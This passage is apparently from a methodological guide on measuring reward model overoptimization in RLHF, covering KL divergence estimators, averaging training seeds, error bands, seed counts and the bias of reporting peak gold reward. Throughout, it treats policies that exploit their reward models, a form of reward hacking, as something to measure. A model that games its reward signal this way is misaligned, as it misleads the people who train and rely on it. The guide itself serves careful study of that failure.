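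Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. In that example, L is itself normally distributed, with mean K (the true KL) and variance 2K, which leads to simple formulas for a single sample:

| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0 | √(2K) |
| k₂ | K²/2 | K√(2 + 2K) |
| k₃ | 0 | √(e^(2K) − 1 − 2K) |

The next table divides these by the true KL. Its first two rows match Schulman's simulations, and the other two apply the formulas to larger divergences.

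| True KL (nats) | k₁ standard deviation | k₂ bias | k₂ standard deviation | k₃ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.0025 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 5 | 4.7 | 2,200 |

The second and third estimators work well when the two distributions are close, as they often are for a single token. For whole responses from a policy that has moved several nats from the initial policy, the plain average is the most precise of the three. The third becomes unusable because a few rare responses that were far more likely under the initial policy have enormous values of e^(−L).

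Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in practice. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, which matches the normal formula's prediction of √(2 × 6.76/512) ≈ 0.16. The third estimator gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute its low average to numerical instability. Missing the rare responses would also make the estimate too low, by about one nat, because e^(−L) is close to zero for most of the others.

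Their own estimator is more precise than any of the three. It calculates the exact KL between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adds up the results. In the two-word example it would give 0.37 whichever word the policy picked. It is unbiased and never negative, and in the GPT-2 experiment its standard deviation was 0.11. That halves the variance, as doubling the number of responses would. It needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while the other estimators need only those of the sampled ones.

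The plain average is usually good enough for drawing an axis. At 20 nats with 1,000 responses, the normal formula gives a standard error of √(40/1,000) = 0.2 nats.

The samples must come from the policy's own unmodified distribution. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for a function that applies the third estimator to each token, the result no longer estimates KL if the tokens come from anywhere else. Coste and colleagues generated responses with top-p set to 0.9 except during PPO training. If they calculated KL on those evaluation responses, top-p sampling would have distorted it by excluding unlikely tokens.

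### What 150 means on the ensemble plots

Coste and colleagues used the half-squared estimator for PPO because the plain one is noisy and can be negative. Most of their runs stayed below a KL of 150, and they cut the others off there to keep the plots legible. How far a policy at 150 had moved depends on whether they squared the log-ratio of the whole response or of each token.

If they squared the whole response's log-ratio L, a plotted value of 150 means that L² averages 300. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of L, which is the true KL, is at most √300 ≈ 17.3 nats. If L is normal, as in Schulman's example, the true KL K solves K + K²/2 = 150, which gives K ≈ 16.3 nats.

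If they squared each token's log-ratio and summed the squares, the true KL would be much larger. Over 256 tokens, the maximum response length, a sum of 150 averages 0.59 per token. Applying the same normal formula to each token gives a KL of about 0.47 nats per token, or 121 in total. For 100-token responses, the total would be 100.

Neither the paper nor the guide to its code, *llm optimization*, specifies which calculation applies, so a policy at 150 could be about 16 nats from its starting point or more than 100.

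This matters for comparisons with best-of-n, where the KL comes from the formula given earlier. Eisenstein and colleagues describe that formula as an upper bound. The best-of-n runs of Coste and colleagues end at 8.4 nats. A PPO policy plotted at 150 looks 18 times as far from the initial policy, but is only about twice as far on the whole-response reading. Coste and colleagues warn in the caption that the two KL scales differ.

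The shape of the curve changes too. The table assumes whole responses and a normal log-ratio.

| True KL (nats) | Half-squared estimate | √ of true KL | √ of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 49.5 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 144 | 4 | 12 |

Coste and colleagues use a square-root scale, as in the earlier work. With this estimator, positions on that scale are nearly proportional to KL itself, so the right-hand side of the curve is more stretched than in a plot of the true √KL. Constants fitted to this curve would not be comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

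The estimator doesn't affect the heights of the curves, and all the PPO runs in the paper use it, so comparisons between those runs are safer. They are still imperfect, because squaring L makes the estimate depend on the spread of L as well as its average. Two policies with an average L of 10 would appear at 58 and 100 on the horizontal axis if their standard deviations were 4 and 10.

### Averaging runs that reach different KL values

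Runs with different training seeds reach different KL values by the same step. Averaging both the KL and the gold reward at each step can therefore produce a point that no run would reach. On the illustrative reinforcement learning curve, a run at 4 nats scores 0.72 and one at 36 nats scores 0.85. Averaging them gives a score of 0.79 at 20 nats, where the curve's actual value is 0.90.

Interpolation avoids this. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) estimated each run's gold reward at a fixed grid of KL values by drawing a straight line between the measurements on either side of each grid point. A run that scores 0.60 at 10 nats and 0.80 at 20 nats gets 0.70 at 15. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals at each grid point by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing runs at random with replacement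 and averaging them to see how much the average varies.

The experiment had only three seeds, so there are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs with replacement. One of these picks the lowest run every time, and another picks the highest every time. Each has a 3.7% chance, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% percentile interval leaves out at each end, so the interval extends from the lowest run to the highest.

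Interpolation also requires KL to rise throughout each run. Noise in the estimate or a KL penalty can make it fall, and the run then has two gold scores for the same KL. Sorting the measurements by KL would mix early and late checkpoints, so it is better to use the gold score from when the run first reaches a given KL, or to plot such runs separately.

Ackermann and colleagues used these curves to test a method that retrains the reward model after every 100,000 responses. The method reuses the original labelled pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter policy, the gold scorer scored the policy's summaries higher than reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

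At each retraining, the method also starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. To check whether a weaker penalty could explain the gain, Ackermann and colleagues varied PPO's penalty. This improved PPO, but their method still had both a higher gold reward at the same KL and a higher maximum gold reward.

Another of their tests suggests that changing the reference point produced much of the gain. In single-seed runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without retraining the reward model. The reweighting was also very mild. With their settings, a pair that had become e⁵⁰ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.95.

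Bucketing the measurements by KL is simpler. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) pooled measurements from eight seeds, divided them into KL ranges, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the gold reward in each range. They scored the policy on 2,000 held-out prompts every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run.

The mean of a bucket gives more weight to runs that stay in it longer. If one run contributes six measurements of 0.4 and another contributes one of 0.8, the pooled mean is 0.46, although the runs average 0.60. Averaging within each run first would weight the runs equally. The standard deviation in a bucket also combines differences between seeds with changes during each run.

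High-KL buckets can contain few measurements. If KL grows with the square of the step number and reaches 200 nats, half of the 20 evaluations fall at or below 50 nats, and the last two are 19.5 nats apart. A 10-nat bucket near the top would contain a measurement from only about half the runs.

Wolf and colleagues studied training in four rounds. Each round collected new preference labels on the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high KL, although some overoptimization remained and the gains were small after the third round. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

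Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round started at a high KL, so their curves had no low-KL part to compare. Wolf and colleagues therefore also plotted gold reward against training steps, which showed that policies that continued directly from an overoptimized one failed to recover.

### Runs that stop early

Interpolation and bucketing can both mislead where some runs have no data. In this invented example, the third run ends before reaching 80 nats.

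| Run | Gold reward at 40 nats | At 80 nats | At 120 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | – | – |
| Average of available runs | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The average rises between 40 and 80 nats, although both runs that continue get worse. Averaging can also exaggerate a decline. If the policies that drift fastest also exploit the reward model most, the high-KL end of the curve contains only the worst runs.

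The simplest solution is to end the averaged curve at the highest KL that every run reaches and draw the rest of each longer run as a separate line. If the average has to extend further, the plot should show how many runs contribute at each point. Extending a stopped run at its last score would mean guessing its score at checkpoints that do not exist.

Where Coste and colleagues cut the horizontal axis at 150, the last visible point of a run is not the end of training, so it may differ from the final gold reward in their bar charts.

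### Undertrained points

Eisenstein and colleagues object to plotting the checkpoints of a single run against KL, which Coste and colleagues did, because a checkpoint may not have the highest reward possible at its KL. Longer training might find another policy with the same KL and a higher reward.

They instead train a separate policy at each of several penalty strengths λ, for a fixed number of steps that is roughly enough to converge, and plot only the end points. The policy that maximises proxy reward minus λ times KL has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL, because a policy with the same KL and a higher proxy reward would score higher on that objective. The end points therefore come closer to the highest proxy reward available at each KL.

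This argument doesn't necessarily hold for gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' penalty experiment, penalised policies had more proxy reward at the same KL, as the argument implies, but no measurable gain in gold reward. In that setting, checkpoints from a single unpenalised run would have given the right gold curve, and the extra runs would have changed only the proxy curve. The experiment covers one pair of model sizes, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for ensembles, whose rewards the policy may exploit more slowly.

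The choice also depends on whether the goal is to decide when to stop a run, which requires checkpoints from that run, or which penalty to use, which requires converged runs at different penalty strengths. With three seeds, comparing ten penalty strengths takes 30 training runs, while a curve through checkpoints takes three.

Amini and colleagues used the converged-run design to compare two ways of calculating the KL penalty's gradient. They trained 18 models with each, at penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Their more precise estimator produced 76% of these. They measured reward with the same sentiment score that the models were trained to raise, so the comparison does not measure overoptimization.

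Penalty strength is not a suitable axis for comparing algorithms. Ackermann and colleagues point out that PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it as a separate term in the loss, so a penalty strength of 0.05 does not restrain the two equally.

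## Combining training seeds and drawing error bands

Training a policy twice with the same settings but different seeds will produce two different gold reward curves. A claim about a training method therefore needs several runs, combined into one curve with an error band. How to combine the runs and compute the band depends on which parts of the experiment received new seeds.

### Three levels of repetition

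A gold reward experiment uses random numbers at three stages. Reward model training uses them to order the data and initialize the output layer. Policy training uses them to order the prompts and sample rollouts. Evaluation uses them to sample the responses that the gold scorer rates. Repeating a later stage with the earlier ones fixed supports a narrower claim than repeating all three.

| New seeds for | Kept fixed | Claim the repetitions support |
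|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reward model and policy | This saved policy has a gold reward of about x |
| Policy training and evaluation | Reward model | PPO against this reward model leads to about x |
| All three stages | Preference data, base models, gold scorer | Reward models built this way lead to about x |

When the reward model is an ensemble, the last row requires a new ensemble each time. Three PPO runs against the same five members measure how much PPO results vary with that ensemble fixed. Showing that ensembles in general beat single reward models requires several ensembles, and five five-member ensembles with no members in common require 25 reward models. Drawing overlapping ensembles from a smaller pool requires fewer reward models, but two random five-member ensembles from a pool of ten share 2.5 members on average, so their results are not independent.

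Suppose an experimenter trains five reward models and runs PPO three times against each. Let σ_RM be the standard deviation between reward models and σ_policy the standard deviation between policy runs that use the same reward model. The average of all 15 runs has variance

σ_RM²/5 + σ_policy²/15

The first term is divided by only five because the three runs against one reward model share that model's errors. With the invented values σ_RM = 0.08 and σ_policy = 0.06, there are several ways to spend 15 policy runs:

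| Reward models | Policy runs for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.039 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.026 |

The experimenter in the first row would not notice the problem. The 15 runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the standard error would appear to be 0.015, less than a fifth of the true standard error for a claim about the recipe.

The correct standard error for the five-by-three design comes from averaging the three runs for each reward model, then dividing the standard deviation of the five averages by √5. Treating all 15 runs as independent would give about 0.025 instead of 0.039.

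If reward models take little compute to train compared with policies, it is best to train a new one for every policy run. This design cannot separate the variance due to the reward model from the variance due to the policy run, but training two policies against some of the reward models is enough to estimate both.

Differences between reward model seeds can be large. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, one reward model did not overoptimize, and it differed only in its seed from those that did.

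### What a shaded band means

Let s be the standard deviation of the gold reward across n independent runs at one point on the curve. Papers draw bands of one standard error (s/√n), one standard deviation (s), or a 95% confidence interval. With few runs, the confidence interval should be a t-interval, with half-width t × s/√n. The multiplier t accounts for s being an estimate. It is 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as n grows.

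With three runs from a normal distribution, a band extending t standard errors on each side of the sample mean covers the true mean with probability t/√(2 + t²). The coverage is 1/√3, or 58%, for a band of one standard error (t = 1) and √(3/5), or 77%, for a band of one standard deviation (t = √3).

| Band | Half-width, 3 seeds | Coverage, 3 seeds | Half-width, 8 seeds | Coverage, 8 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
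| 1 standard error | 0.58s | 58% | 0.35s | 65% |
| 1.96 standard errors | 1.13s | 81% | 0.69s | 91% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.00s | 77% | 1.00s | 97% |
| 95% t-interval | 2.48s | 95% | 0.84s | 95% |

If three runs end at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the standard error band extends from 0.64 to 0.76, while the 95% t-interval extends from 0.45 to 0.95. A reader who mistakes the standard error band for the 95% interval will think the result is about four times as precise as it is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) advises against plotting standard errors for this reason. It compares them to a confidence interval with a low confidence level, and suggests choosing the level deliberately.

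A confidence interval describes the average over many runs, but someone who plans to train one policy needs to know how much single runs vary. Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval for this purpose, which is a range that contains a stated share of all possible runs with a stated confidence. With more runs, a tolerance interval settles at a fixed width instead of shrinking towards zero as a confidence interval does. They calculated tolerance intervals from 50 runs of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on a simulated driving task.

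Three runs are far too few to estimate the range that most runs would fall within. If we assume nothing about the shape of the distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest of 46 runs has a 95% chance of containing at least 90% of possible runs. With three runs, the chance is 3%.

An error band across training seeds doesn't include errors that all the runs share, such as the error from an easy set of held-out prompts. The points along the curve also come from the same few runs, so lucky seeds can raise the whole curve. The caption should therefore state the number of runs, the type of band, and which stages received new seeds.

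### How much runs differ

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. To measure run-to-run variation, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed for the starting weights and data order. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 points on the same test, a standard deviation of 4.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they abandoned five conclusions they had written down.

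They describe this training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points from the limited number of test questions. This compares spreads in points rather than variances. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the sampling standard deviation is about 1.7 points, and the variance between runs (the squared standard deviation) is about six times the sampling variance.

The variation between runs also depended on the metric. The lowest-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, but the typical length of the reasoning only ranged from 132 to 152 words. These runs used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, each run also generates its own training data, which adds another source of variation.

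*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can vary between reinforcement learning runs. The experiments rewarded responses at random, so the reward contained no information about which answers were right. In one experiment, 32 runs started from a model that answered 20.5% of held-out maths problems correctly, and the best run ended at 68.5%.

In another, eight runs started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average, which gives a final mean of about 40%. Four of them reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged 17% or less, and the overall mean describes neither group. Three seeds from such a distribution have a one in four chance of all succeeding or all failing, and either result would produce a fairly narrow band around a misleading mean. Random rewards are an extreme case, and a reward model that pushes every run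 in the same direction should cause less scatter.

In their plots, Mao and colleagues highlight the highest accuracy across seeds at each step. This suits their question of how much a model can improve, but the line may not follow any single run, and it rises as runs are added. For normally distributed scores, the highest of four runs is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of eight is 1.4, and the highest of 32 is 2.1. One of their figures shows the best of four runs with correct rewards and the best of eight with random rewards, which gives the random rewards a slight advantage.

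Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of seeds affects precision in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots that must obey safety limits. They ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and expressed the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The drop from three to five seeds is close to what the t formula predicts, a fall from 2.48 to 1.24 standard deviations. With ten seeds, the half-width was still around 30% on the hardest tasks but about 5% on the easiest.

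On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to score similarly. For t-intervals on normally distributed scores, this should happen only about one time in 30, so seeing it on two tasks suggests that some runs did unusually well or badly.

Rare failures are hard to detect with few seeds. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5% of runs fail badly. At that rate, three runs have an 86% chance of including no failure, and ten runs have a 60% chance. In their example of a ten-run sample without failures, four of the five kinds of confidence interval they tried missed the true mean. They needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean.

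### How many seeds a comparison needs

To compare two methods with n runs each, the standard formula is

n = 2σ²(z_α + z_β)²/Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference the experimenter wants to detect. With the same targets as for held-out prompts, z_α is 1.96 (a 5% risk of a false alarm) and z_β is 0.84 (an 80% chance of detection), so (z_α + z_β)² is again about 7.85.

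Verma applies this formula to reinforcement learning runs with automatically checked answers, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds. To detect a gain of 0.05, each method needs 2 × 0.0025 × 7.85/0.0025 = 15.7 runs, which rounds up to 16. A gain of 0.03 requires 44 runs and a gain of 0.02 requires 99. (A caption in the book calls a gain of 0.05 defensible with three seeds, but the table it describes and the formula both put the threshold at 16.)

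The formula assumes that σ is known, so it is optimistic for small experiments. It implies that three runs per method can detect a difference of 2.3σ. A t-test has to estimate σ from the same runs, so the difference must be about 3.1σ for the same chance of detection, which is a gain of about 0.15 when σ = 0.05.

The value of σ must come from separate training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test, because neither measures how much results vary between seeds. Even then, an estimate from a small pilot is very imprecise. From their three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points. They estimate that a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, requires about 11 seeds per method. The same formula gives 3 seeds if σ is at the lower end of that interval and 406 if it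 is at the upper end.

Testing several methods against one baseline requires more runs. Suppose an experimenter compares five rules for combining ensemble members, each against a single reward model. The Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted false alarm risk for each comparison from 5% to 1%. This raises z_α to 2.58, and the number of runs needed to detect a gain of 0.05 rises from 16 to 24. Patterson and colleagues suggest asking a narrower question and comparing fewer methods.

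Reducing σ can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma found that a model with weights stored in 4-bit format varied about a third as much between seeds as the same model at normal precision, so one comparison needed about 7 seeds instead of 56. More precise evaluation also helps, because the spread between runs includes evaluation noise. If σ is 0.05 and the evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, removing that noise leaves √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04, and 11 runs are enough to detect a gain of 0.05.

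### Pairing runs by seed

Experimenters often train two methods with the same seeds and compare them seed by seed. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* with a 9-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They compared DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a new method that gives more weight to the parts of a response that depend on important regions of the image. They scored the methods by average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

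| Seed | DAPO | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |
| Mean | 84.54 | 87.68 | 3.15 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

A paired t-test uses only the last column. The mean difference has a standard error of 0.61/√3 = 0.35, so t = 3.15/0.35 = 9.00. With three pairs, p = 0.012, so if the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large relative to its standard error would appear 1.2% of the time. The 95% interval is 3.15 ± 4.303 × 0.35, or 1.64 to 4.65 points.

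An unpaired test on the same six scores gives an interval of 2.40 to 3.89 points, about half as wide as the paired one, with p = 0.0003. Its standard error is √((0.32² + 0.34²)/3) = 0.27. The multiplier is 2.776 instead of 4.303 because the unpaired test estimates the variance from both groups. Both tests support a real gain on these benchmarks.

Pairing made the result less precise because the two methods' scores were negatively correlated across seeds (−0.69). This is probably chance, since with only three pairs of unrelated scores, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, occurs about half the time. The experimenter should choose the test before seeing the data, rather than pick whichever gives the narrower interval afterward.

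If two methods' scores have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ across n seeds, the variance of the mean paired difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Pairing removes the variation the methods share but leaves fewer independent values from which to estimate the variance. The paired interval is typically narrower than the unpaired one only if ρ is above about 0.58 with three seeds, or about 0.14 with ten.

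Sharing a seed may not produce much correlation in language model training. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the seed controlled the data order and the sampling of rollouts. After the first update, the two policies have different weights, so the same random numbers can select different tokens. DAPO also discards prompts whose sampled responses all receive the same reward, which changes the data the policy learns from.

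Two runs with the same seed can still have different starting conditions if the program takes all its random numbers from one generator. Patterson and colleagues give the example of two networks of different sizes, where initialising the larger one uses more random numbers and so changes everything the program randomises afterwards. They recommend a separate generator for each component. In preference training, this would mean separate generators for the prompt order, the starting weights and the rollouts.

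Pairing by reward model is more promising. Suppose we compare two PPO settings using five reward models, with one run per setting on each. With the values used earlier, σ_RM = 0.08 and σ_policy = 0.06, the correlation between paired runs is 0.08²/(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.64 if a reward model affects both settings equally. Pairing then reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.063 to 0.038 and narrows the 95% interval from ±0.146 to ±0.105. The benefit is smaller if one setting is less sensitive to a bad reward model, because the reward model's effect no longer fully cancels.

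Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting the paired difference at each step of a training curve with its own interval, much as Miller does for benchmark scores.

### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Much current practice in combining runs comes from a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. They recommended reporting the interquartile mean with bootstrap confidence intervals. The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme runs than the ordinary mean, and it uses more of the data than the median.

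The approach suits benchmarks with many tasks, whose scores can be pooled. Three runs on each of 26 video games give 78 scores, and about half of them remain after trimming. A gold reward experiment with one set of prompts and three training runs has only three scores. Trimming a quarter of the scores from each end would remove 0.75 of a score, which common software rounds down to zero, so its "interquartile mean" is just the mean. If the outer runs are instead given partial weight, the three Greek scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 have an interquartile mean of 75.0, compared with a mean of 73.8 and a median of 76.2.

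The bootstrap is also unreliable with three runs. Its 95% percentile interval extends from the lowest run to the highest, as in the plots by Ackermann and colleagues. That interval misses the median of the underlying distribution whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so the actual coverage is 75%. A t-interval has the right coverage if the scores are normally distributed, but three runs are too few to check whether they are.

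With more runs, the bootstrap is a good default because it does not require a normal distribution. Patterson and colleagues recommend it for most comparisons and note that methods with even weaker assumptions can be impractical. In one of their examples, an interval based on the Bernstein bound, which holds for any distribution of bounded scores, needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference that the bootstrap detected with 30.

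Trimming also discards failures that may be the most important result, and adding more runs does not fix this. Patterson and colleagues saw the same algorithm occasionally fail catastrophically on nearly every task they tested, including simulated landers that flew away and agents that learned to jump off a cliff every time. An interquartile mean would usually leave these failures out. If one policy in ten exploits its reward model and collapses, a study of overoptimization should report it.

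Trimming can discard successes too. In a further experiment by Mao and colleagues, 16 runs gained 4.5 percentage points on average, and the best one rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run contributed 66.5/16 = 4.2 points of the average gain, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points each on average. The interquartile mean would leave out the exceptional run, and the ordinary mean would make a moderate improvement look typical. A plot of all 16 results shows the one large gain alongside the other results.

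### Averaging runs that peak at different steps

Averaging over seeds can also change the shape of the curve. In this invented example, three runs all reach a gold reward of 1.00 and then decline at the same rate, but they peak at different steps.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
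| 400 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The average peaks at only 0.87. It falls by 0.07 in the 100 steps after its peak, while every individual run falls by 0.20, so overoptimization looks milder than it was in any run. The shaded band is also misleading, because the standard deviation at step 300 is 0.12 even though the three runs have identical peak heights and differ only in timing.

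If each run's curve has a smooth peak of the form P − c(t − t₀)², averaging the runs' curves lowers the maximum by c × v, where v is the mean squared distance of the peak positions from their average. Peaks at steps 200, 300 and 400 give v = 6,667. A centred sliding window would need to be about 283 steps wide to lower a peak by the same amount, so averaging three runs can distort a curve more than heavy smoothing does.

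This could bias a comparison between a single reward model and an ensemble. If the single-model runs peak at widely scattered steps while the ensemble runs peak close together, the ensemble's averaged curve will have a higher peak even if every run reaches the same maximum. Part of the ensemble's apparent advantage would then come from consistent timing, which may help someone who has to choose a stopping step in advance but doesn't raise the reward a run can reach.

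Sudden collapses can also average into a slow decline. Suppose three policies stay at 1.0 and then drop to 0.4, one at step 300, one at 500 and one at 700. The average falls in three steps of 0.2, and with more runs it would look like a smooth slope. An experimenter who saw only the average might conclude that they had plenty of time to notice the decline and stop training.

The simplest remedy is to draw every run as a thin line behind the average, which stays readable with up to about ten runs. Patterson and colleagues also suggest plotting one representative run, the one whose average reward over training is the median across seeds. In their example, that run fluctuated much more from step to step than the mean curve. If runs peak at different steps mainly because some policies drift faster than others, plotting against KL divergence may bring the peaks closer together.

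Aligning the runs at their highest points is riskier. Every noisy curve has a highest point, so the average will spike there even if the true gold reward never changed.

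## Reducing a curve to its peak or final value

Reporting the peak of a noisy curve as a run's result is also misleading, as is reporting the drop from the peak to the final value.

### Five summary numbers

Suppose a run follows the illustrative reinforcement learning curve to 64 nats, where the proxy reward is 1.600 in the same units as the gold reward.

| Summary | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
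| Final gold reward | 0.673 | The policy at the end of training |
| Peak gold reward | 0.896 | The best checkpoint |
| Drop from peak to end | 0.223 | The loss from training too long |
| KL at the peak | 20 nats | How far the policy can move before the gold reward falls |
| Final gap between proxy and gold | 0.927 | How much the proxy overstates quality |

If the same run stopped at 16 nats, its peak and final values would both be 0.891 and the drop would be zero.

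Papers differ in how they measure overoptimization. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, describes it as a decline in a gold or held-out metric, which corresponds to the drop. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between proxy and gold reward. If gold reward levels off while proxy reward keeps rising, the gap grows but there is no drop.

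A gap between averages can also miss disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore standardise both rewards and compare their whole distributions, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. But this comparison ignores which response received which score. If the gold scorer gives two responses 0 and 1 and the proxy gives them 1 and 0, the distributions are identical even though the two models rank the responses in opposite order.

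### How noise creates a peak and a decline

Suppose a run's true gold reward stays at 0.70 for 30 checkpoints, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 30 errors is on average 2.04 standard deviations above zero, so the expected peak is 0.80. The expected final value is still 0.70, so the expected drop from peak to final value is 0.10.

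The first measurement also averages 0.70, so the curve appears to rise by 0.10 and then fall by 0.10. The peak is equally likely to be at any checkpoint, so the KL at the peak is random, and in 28 out of 30 such runs the peak is between the first and last checkpoints. A flat run measured with noise therefore looks like a run with overoptimization.

The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints and in direct proportion to the standard error:

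| Checkpoints | Standard error 0.02 | Standard error 0.05 | Standard error 0.177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Only errors that differ between checkpoints contribute to the bias. With the variances assumed earlier, this error is 0.02 for one response to each of 1,000 shared prompts and 0.177 for a fresh batch of 32 rollouts. A sliding window reduces the bias but also flattens real peaks. The bias is also smaller if the true curve has a clear peak. If only five of the 30 checkpoints are close enough to the top to have the highest measured value, the bias is about 0.06.

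A noisier method therefore gets a higher peak. If two methods have a true gold reward of 0.70 but standard errors of 0.05 and 0.10, their expected peaks are 0.80 and 0.90. The noisier method looks better by 0.10 and seems to overoptimize twice as much. Averaging one method over more seeds than another can create the same imbalance. If the peak of a single-seed curve is biased by 0.10, averaging the curves of three seeds before taking the peak reduces the bias to 0.06. Taking each run's peak before averaging leaves the bias at 0.10, however many seeds there are.

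Dai and colleagues judge their method both by whether it reaches the highest gold reward and by whether the gold reward keeps rising. The trend is safer evidence because it depends on the whole curve.

Some of the variation between checkpoints is real, so choosing the one with the highest measured reward brings some real gain. If the true rewards vary around a constant level with standard deviation τ and the measurements have standard error σ, the real share of the apparent gain is τ²/(τ² + σ²). With τ = 0.03 and σ = 0.05, the best-scoring of 30 checkpoints appears to be 0.12 above average but is actually 0.03 above it.

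### Choosing on one half of the prompts and reporting on the other

Splitting the held-out prompts removes this bias:

1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves.
2. Find the checkpoint with the highest average gold reward on one half.
3. Report that checkpoint's score on the other half. To measure the drop, subtract the final checkpoint's score on that same half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results. Many random splits give a steadier answer.

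The two halves have to contain different prompts. If they contained different responses to the same prompts, a checkpoint that happened to suit those prompts would score well on both.

Splitting the prompt list in half requires no new responses if the experimenter has saved the score for every prompt, but it makes each standard error 1.41 times as large. The alternative is to choose a checkpoint using the full list, then score it and the final checkpoint on new prompts. With 1,000 new prompts and four responses per prompt from each checkpoint, that takes 8,000 responses, or about 27 GPU-minutes at the earlier rate of 0.2 GPU-seconds per response.

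Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the apparent gain from choosing the best checkpoint remains on questions not used to choose it. They used 75 runs in which language models learned from worked answers, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. The most accurate checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on the half of the test questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34).

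When selection and evaluation both used the full test set, the lead was 0.97 points. If the lead were entirely due to noise, doubling the number of questions should reduce it from 1.33 to 1.33/√2 ≈ 0.94 points, which is close to the observed lead.

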